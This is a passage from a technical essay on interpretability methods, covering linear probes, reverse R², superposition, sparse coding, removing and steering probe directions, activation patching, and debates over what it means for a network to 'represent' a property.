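Positions therefore account for much more of the variance in the trained network than in the untrained copy, but the trained network is far from a linear world model. On the underwater scenes, its reverse R² was 35% of the ceiling, compared with 5% for the untrained copy. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but a lower reverse R² (0.169 against 0.257). A researcher who compared only probe scores would wrongly conclude that positions account for a larger share of the variance in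 the largest network.

Comparing the trained network with raw pixels makes the effect of training look less impressive. On the same scenes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, a linear probe on the raw pixels had a forward R² of 0.995. The reverse R² was 0.17, or 42% of the ceiling. DINOv3 reached 31% of the ceiling, averaged over both styles. By this measure, the images are about as close to a linear world model of the positions as the trained network is.

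Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer the strongest sign that DINOv3 encodes position in a general way, because the gap in correlation between the trained and untrained networks was nearly the same within a style (0.41) and across styles (0.42). But the trained network's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, so the variance explained fell from roughly 83% to 42%. Transfer was also less clear for other networks. For CLIP, which learned from images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34 with training and 0.31 without. For a ResNet-50, the untrained copy did better, with 0.46 against 0.27 for the trained one.

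On simpler images, the untrained network can have a higher reverse R² than the trained one. On dSprites, which has images of a single white shape on a black background, DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.42 and a reverse R² of 0.09, while its untrained copy had a forward R² of 0.16 and a reverse R² of 0.61. The untrained activations varied almost entirely along one or two directions, and for such simple images most of this variation was linear in the properties. A high reverse R² therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about the properties.

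The reverse R² also depends on what else varies in the data. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* measures something similar in language models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The paper approximates each activation by a sum of learned vectors for the subject, verb and object. These sums explained more than 60% of the variance in three language models and more than 90% in three models built to produce sentence vectors. These figures are much higher than DINOv3's partly because nothing else in the sentences changes. In ordinary text, the same three words would explain much less of the variance.

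### Rare features and curved arrangements

Kutluozen and colleagues concede that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration undervalue properties with little variance. Rare features have this problem. A feature present in half of the inputs has a variance of 0.25, while one present in 1% has a variance of about 0.01. Even if both move the activation equally far along their directions, the common feature contributes about 25 times as much variance. A feature such as "the user is describing a medical emergency" could therefore be perfectly linear and important to the output but still have a reverse R² near zero.

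The measures also undervalue curved encodings. Lee and colleagues list studies in which GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, day k (from 0 to 6) has the activation (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). The day doesn't vary along a fixed direction, but a linear probe with seven classes still identifies every day perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one point from the other six.

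If we record the day as a number from 0 to 6, the reverse R² is only 0.33, although the activation contains nothing except the day. If we record it as a sine and a cosine, or as seven yes-or-no labels, the reverse R² is 1. With the seven labels, the circle also satisfies the equation of Garg and colleagues, because each day has its own fixed vector. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. In the experiments, coding the properties differently reversed which network, trained or untrained, had the higher reverse R² in two of six comparisons on simple image sets.

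### More features than dimensions

A linear probe can also fail on a linear representation. This can happen under *superposition*, where a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so some feature directions have to overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the smallest case of superposition, with two features in one dimension, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance. Suppose the activation is h = z₁ − z₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p, independently of the other, and 0 otherwise. Both features contribute equally to the variance of h, so a linear regression for z₁ has an R² of 0.5 for every p. The non-linear function max(0, h) is wrong only when both features are present. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 for p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features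 become rarer. A linear classifier does just as well on this activation, because a threshold at 0.5 makes exactly the same mistakes as max(0, h).

Linear classifiers can also fail when a model represents three features in two dimensions. Suppose "question" adds (3, 0) to the activation, "negated" adds (0, 3) and "past tense" adds (2, 2), and no sentence has more than two of these features.

| Features present | Activation | Past tense |
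|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | no |
| question | (3, 0) | no |
| negated | (0, 3) | no |
| past | (2, 2) | yes |
| past, question | (5, 2) | yes |
| past, negated | (2, 5) | yes |
| question, negated | (3, 3) | no |

The rule for past tense puts a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the other two, so it is linear in the features. But no linear probe on the activations can classify all seven cases correctly. The activation (3, 3) is the average of the three past-tense activations, (2, 2), (5, 2) and (2, 5), so its score is the average of their scores. A probe that gives all three a positive score must also give (3, 3) a positive score, although (3, 3) is not past tense. A non-linear probe can classify all seven cases correctly because no two have the same activation.

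Garg and colleagues call such failures *interference*. A probe for one feature should respond to that feature's vector and be perpendicular to the vectors of all the others. Without the "negated" feature, the weights (0, ½) would be perfect, since they give 1 for (2, 2) and 0 for (3, 0). The feature vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other. With all three features, the weights would have to be perpendicular to both (3, 0) and (0, 3), but in two dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

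### Combinations missing from the training data

In this example, the training data may not reveal the failure. If they contain no negated present-tense questions, the rule "past if the two entries add up to more than 3.5" classifies the other six cases correctly. In the missing seventh case, the entries add up to 6, so the probe wrongly classifies it as "past" with high confidence. Every linear probe that gets the other six right makes this mistake, so more data of the same kind or a better optimiser would not help.

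*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure on artificial activations with up to 10,000 features, ten of them active at a time. The label was whether the first feature's value was above 0.5. In the training data, the first feature occurred only with features from one half of the list, and in the test data only with features from the other half.

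They compared a linear probe with *sparse coding*, which looks for a small number of features whose vectors add up to the activation. With up to 500 features, the linear probe was 83% accurate on the new combinations. Sparse coding was 92% accurate when it had to learn the feature vectors from data and about 97% accurate when it was given the true ones. So the label was recoverable, but a linear probe couldn't recover it fully. With many more features, sparse coding learned the wrong vectors and did worse than the linear probe.

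Some of the linear probe's errors on the new combinations may come from a shifted threshold, since its AUROC there was about 0.93. Comparing the AUROC with the accuracy is inexact, because the AUROC comes from a regression on the feature's value and the accuracy comes from a classifier fitted afterwards.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy and the linear probe 95.6%. The test texts were not chosen to combine concepts in new ways, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that is. They present the result as evidence that sparse coding is practical at this scale, and leave testing for the failure on new combinations to future work.

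### How often superposition defeats a probe

Garg and colleagues prove how many dimensions are necessary to read features back from every possible combination. If at most k of m features are active at once, non-linear methods need a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, while linear readout needs one roughly proportional to k². For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put this at about 920 dimensions for non-linear methods and 20,000 for linear ones. Many language models have activations with around 4,000 entries, which is between the two. (These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only rough.)

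But the theorem concerns the worst combination of features, and a probe's loss is an average. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for a typical combination the number of dimensions has to grow only in proportion to k, times the logarithm of m. His argument assumes random feature directions and values no larger than 1. Without noise, the chance that the other active features shift the reading of one given feature by more than ε is at most

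2 exp(−dε² / 2k)

With d = 4,096, k = 100 and ε = 0.5, this is about 1.2%. Reading all million features correctly at once, with a 1% chance of any error, would require about 15,000 dimensions by the same formula, but a probe needs to read only one feature. Under these assumptions, superposition would rarely stop a linear probe from detecting whether a feature is fully present or absent.

Real feature directions aren't random, which can help or hurt. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they usually occur together. In most texts the overlap does no harm, since each is evidence for the other. But in "Christmas in July", a probe for "December" might respond to "Christmas". The probe's average loss on ordinary text would hardly reveal this error.

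A successful linear probe is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation, unless the definition requires only a linear readout. If a probe succeeds, the reverse R² and a test under new conditions can show how much of the activation the property organises. If it fails, a non-linear probe or sparse coding can show whether the property was present but overlapped with others. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions from networks with low scores on their measures to be less reliable for changing a model's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but they haven't tested this.

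## Whether the model uses what the probe recovers

A probe is trained on activations and labels, without any information about what the model does with the activations afterwards. Suppose an activation has two entries that both equal 1 for past tense and 0 for present, and the next layer multiplies the first entry by zero. A probe can predict tense perfectly from the first entry alone, even though changing that entry would not change the model's output.

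Even when a probe predicts the model's own behaviour, the model may not use what the probe recovers. For example, a probe may predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an earlier layer could contain some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. To find out whether the probed activations themselves affect the refusal, researchers have to change them.

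### A property with no use in training

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all, so tense could not help with the task. They trained comparison networks on equally many unrestricted pairs. A small non-linear probe then predicted tense from each network's sentence vectors, for which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

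| Network | Accuracy on tense, mixed training data (%) | Accuracy on tense, past-tense training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| recurrent, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large amount of text. When the team started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 61–64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data.

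In an artificial version of the task, the network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The team inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe trained on the network's vectors predicted well above chance whether a string contained it. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this irrelevant information.

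A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that the task required the property. But a property can be useless for a task and still affect the output. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might well respond differently to present-tense ones, because nothing in its training discouraged that. The experiment didn't test whether the property affected the output, because it didn't change the activations.

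### Removing a direction

The simplest way to change an activation is to delete the part of it that lies along the probe's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the score w·h is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times w from h leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08), whose score is 0. The model then continues its computation with h′ in place of h.

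A perfect removal would delete everything the activation contains about tense, and nothing else. Whether the model then made more mistakes would show whether it needs that information at that point. Real removals can leave some information about tense behind and delete other information. For example, properties that correlate with tense may lie partly along w and be removed too. If the scores normally lie between 40 and 44, setting them to 0 can also cause mistakes because later layers don't normally receive such a score. Replacing each score with the average score avoids this problem.

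In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the 768-dimensional activations of BERT's last layer. They used *iterative nullspace projection*, which fits a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats on what is left until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

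| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any information was removed. Linear probes recovered phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, but removing the boundary information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. For names, the probe's advantage was only 7 points, but removing the information about them lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points.

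Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties they studied. With only six properties, the test could have missed a fairly strong correlation, so the phrase boundary result is better evidence. One of the six, grammatical relations, hardly counts, because the team had to delete 738 of the 768 directions to erase it, and deleting that many random directions was enough to reduce the model's accuracy to 12%.

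BERT's errors suggest that removing part of speech had a more specific effect than simply breaking the model. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess hidden words, its accuracy fell by 66 points on determiners such as "the" but only 9 on nouns. It also predicted nouns and verbs more often in place of determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Among 12,700 such cases, it did this 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

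The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer, where a single step remains before BERT predicts the word. BERT may already have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When the team removed phrase ends at other layers in the hidden-word version, the loss was largest at layer 6.

### When the property survives the removal

Many researchers delete only one direction instead of repeating the procedure until every linear probe fails. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that deleting one direction can't test whether a model needs a property, because the property usually remains in the activations.

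In Jiang's example, the activation is (y, y), so it contains the label twice. If the probe uses the first entry, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). A new probe can still read the label from the second entry without any loss, whichever entry the model uses. But the model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first entry and stays the same if it uses the second.

Jiang checked for this in small networks trained on three artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s (*parity*). He trained each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture four times. After deleting one direction from the activations, he fitted a new probe to them. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. In a transformer trained on brackets, both probes had perfect accuracy, but the deletion reduced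 the model's performance on the task by almost a third. On parity, the deletion reduced performance by at most 5%.

The loss on brackets still shows that the model's output depended on the deleted direction, which is evidence that the model used the bracket information. It doesn't show that the model needed that information. The small loss on parity doesn't show whether the model used parity.

When Jiang removed one direction after another, the networks lost, in nine of ten combinations, 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy on parity and on composing permutations. Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%. A researcher who had deleted only one direction would have concluded that these networks did not use what the probe found.

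In most combinations, the longer procedure reached Jiang's limit of 100 directions, out of 128 dimensions, before a fresh probe fell to chance. Deleting that many directions probably removes other information too, and the random subspaces control for the number of dimensions but not for how much the activations vary along them. The procedure also leaves non-linear information intact. In one run on parity, 23 deletions reduced a fresh linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%, barely above chance, but the model solved the task as well as before.

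Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model, on the bracket task. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 11, the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Moving an activation along a direction

Instead of deleting a score, one can raise or lower it:

h′ = h + αw

Researchers call this *steering*. The strength α determines how far the activation moves. To change a probe's score from s to t, one adds (t − s)W/‖W‖² to the activation, where W is the probe's weight vector.

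Ideally, steering would have the same effect on the model as a real difference in the input. Steering a present-tense sentence towards "past" should make the model continue it as it would the past-tense sentence. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) includes this standard in its definition of *steerability* for models that control robots. It compares a model's actions after steering with its actions when the situation has really changed.

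A change in the output shows only that later layers respond to the added vector. They may be responding to another property that lies partly along w, such as formality, or to a vector so large that no real input would produce it. If nothing changes, α may have been too small, or the measured behavior may already have been at the limit it was being pushed toward. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a perfectly accurate probe for truth whose direction had no effect when the researchers added it at up to 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. But the model had answered none of the 1,000 test questions truthfully before the addition, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

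Because of these ambiguities, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either one alone. Steering can also succeed where reading fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding certain vectors made language models perform a task even when the *logit lens* didn't recover the relevant information. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation without any fitting, so a trained linear probe might still have recovered it.

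### Replacing an activation

In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on a source input, saves an activation, and inserts it at the same layer and position while the model processes a target input. If the output moves towards the answer for the source, something in that activation affects the output. Unlike steering, patching uses a vector that the model has computed, though the activations around it come from the target input.

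Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes. This type of network divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. One image contained shapes A and B, and another contained only A, in the same place. When they copied the activation at A in the middle layers from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. The patch at A looked the same in both images, so its activation must have contained information about the rest of the image.

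Yet linear probes predicted the total count poorly from such patches in the middle layers. In the final layers, the probes' accuracy rose above 90%, but replacing the patches' activations no longer changed the answer. The model computes its answer from a summary token. Probes on this token exceeded 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing it changed the answer only in the final layers.

Probe accuracy was high where replacement had no effect and low where it had one. The architecture partly explains this. After the last layer, the patches cannot affect the output, however much information they contain about the count. The summary token receives new information from the patches at each layer, as Huang and Chang note, so a count inserted there may not last. An intervention at one position can therefore fail even if the model uses the same information from elsewhere.

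The low accuracy in the middle layers is less certain, because the probes had only 750 training images for ten classes and 768 entries, and more data might have improved them. But further replacements also suggest that the patches contained only rough information about the count. Copying one shape's activation from a three-shape run into a one-shape run raised the answer to 2, never to 3.

Replacement can also target a single direction v of length 1. One then copies only the source's score along v and leaves the rest of the target's activation alone:

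h′ = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v

This tests a more specific claim, but it can produce an effect through a path the model never normally uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) attributes this point to work by Makelov and others. Suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for present tense and +1 for past, but later layers ignore it. The second entry is always 0, although later layers would produce the past tense if it were 1. Let v = (1, 1)/√2, with (−1, 0) as the target and (1, 0) as the source. The scores differ by √2, so the formula adds (1, 1) to the target and gives (0, 1). The output switches to the past tense, even though neither entry normally controls the tense.

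Replacing the whole activation would expose the problem. The result would be (1, 0), and the output would stay in the present.

### Why an accurate probe can have an inert direction

An intervention can also fail because the probe found the right information but points in a poor direction. Emneby and colleagues show how this happens in linear regression when there is no penalty. They describe each activation by its principal components. Because these are uncorrelated, the squared error splits into a separate problem for each component, and the best weight for a component is

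weight = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the component's covariance with the label in the training data, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty on a squared error summed over examples. A component unrelated to the label still has some covariance with it by chance, typically about σ/√n if the label has variance 1. Without a penalty, its weight is about 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

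Suppose a probe is trained on 8,000 examples. Component A of the activations has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the label, and the model uses it. Component B is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The probe gives A a weight of 0.5, as it should, but gives B a weight of about 11. This hardly affects the predictions because B's values are so small, but the probe's direction now points almost entirely along B. If the source and the target differ by 2 along A, copying the score along this direction changes A by only about 0.004. The output stays the same, so one might conclude that the model ignores a property it uses.

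A penalty of λ = 80 barely changes the weight on A but reduces the weight on B to about 0.001. The direction then points along A, and the same intervention has nearly its full effect.

To test this on Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues had the model complete sentences like "{name} was born in 19" and predicted the person's birth year from the activation at the name. They then copied scores between people and measured the squared error between the model's expected decade and the source's decade. For comparison, they also fitted a direction to minimise this *intervention loss* rather than to predict the birth year.

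| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the direction fitted to interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| fitted to interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

With no intervention, the loss is also 13.7. The best-fitting probe's direction therefore had no measurable effect, while the ridge direction roughly halved the loss. An angle of 26° is small in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

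The probe losses in the table come from the training data. In a separate split, the unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. An ordinary held-out test would have raised doubts about the unpenalised probe.

Emneby and colleagues trained probes on a small transformer that had learned sequences from a three-state random process. The probes predicted how likely each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. On new sequences, the unpenalised probe's loss was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but steering along the unpenalised probe's directions had virtually no effect. Chance covariance can't fully explain this, because the result was the same when the team fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The activations do contain information about the hidden states along directions of very low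 variance. The team doesn't know where that information comes from, and the network apparently doesn't use it.

They recommend choosing the ridge penalty λ by its intervention loss instead of its prediction loss. This improved their ridge probes. They chose λ on the same data they report, but tried only about a dozen values. Larger penalties eventually made the intervention loss worse again. The theory covers regression on continuous labels, so logistic probes may behave differently. A similar problem can still affect logistic probes trained on standardised activations, because converting the weights back to the original scale gives more weight to entries that hardly vary. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, the activations varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one.

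### A truth direction that changes answers

Removing a probe's direction sometimes changes a model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A truth direction in layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. When they removed this direction, the model changed its answer on 18.1% of the statements, and every response was still a valid "True" or "False".

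They also used a *sparse autoencoder* to split the activations into features. Deleting 16 random features changed only 0.7% of the answers. Deleting a random direction, or one with the same variance as the truth direction, would have been a closer comparison.

The features best aligned with the probe's direction weren't the most influential. Deleting the 16 best-aligned features changed 6.8% of answers. Deleting 16 features that were well aligned and that the output was also sensitive to changed 12.1%, although it changed the probe's score less.

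In a test with 800 statements, deleting those 16 more influential features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features supply evidence for "True". But deleting them would have the same effect if the features pushed every answer towards "True" by a similar amount, in which case the model would not be using them to tell true statements from false ones. Copying the score from a true statement to a false one, as Emneby and colleagues did with birth years, would test this more directly.

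### The dispute over "encodes"

Whether BERT's last layer encodes where phrases begin depends on what "encode" means. Ravichander and colleagues would probably say it does, since they call a property "incidentally encoded" when a probe can recover it but the task doesn't need it. Elazar and colleagues similarly distinguish encoded information from used information. Other authors hold that a state represents something only if it plays a part in the model's behaviour.

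*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of the word "represent" into three levels. At the broadest level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second level, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. Linear decoding is a standard test of whether the format is usable. At the strictest level, the system must actually use the information. Baker and colleagues don't consider any level more correct than the others, since each suits a different kind of research.

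In the broadest usage, a model represents anything that a decoder of any kind could recover from its activations. This suits questions about what someone could extract from stored activations, but it is uninformative about a particular model, since even an untrained language model would then represent everything its input determines. Requiring the decoder to be linear makes the claim more informative, and researchers can test it without intervening on the model. By this definition, BERT's last layer represents phrase beginnings, although removing that information made no difference to its predictions.

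The philosopher Harding argued for a stricter standard in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that, under this standard, the model must use the information about a property to perform a particular task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose a model reads "They put it on the shelf yesterday", a probe on its activation indicates the present tense, and the model continues in the present tense. If the model uses that activation to choose the tense, the activation has misrepresented the tense, which explains the mistaken continuation. Otherwise, the probe's reading is just wrong.

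*Representation in large language models* objects to both conditions. If representation always depends on a task, a researcher can't simply say that a model represents tense, and has to add "for translation" or "for continuing this text". The paper also denies that misrepresentation explains failures by itself, and so leaves it out of its own criteria. The first objection is weaker for probing, because each experiment already concerns a particular layer, dataset and task.

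*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires more than an effect on the output. Later processing must also respond to what the state is *about*, not just to its position among other states. None of the interventions described here can clearly establish this, because each changes an activation's position and measures the result.

Joshi and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by limiting each claim to what its evidence supports. An accurate probe supports "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here". If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can report that effect for the conditions tested without claiming to have found *the* refusal mechanism.
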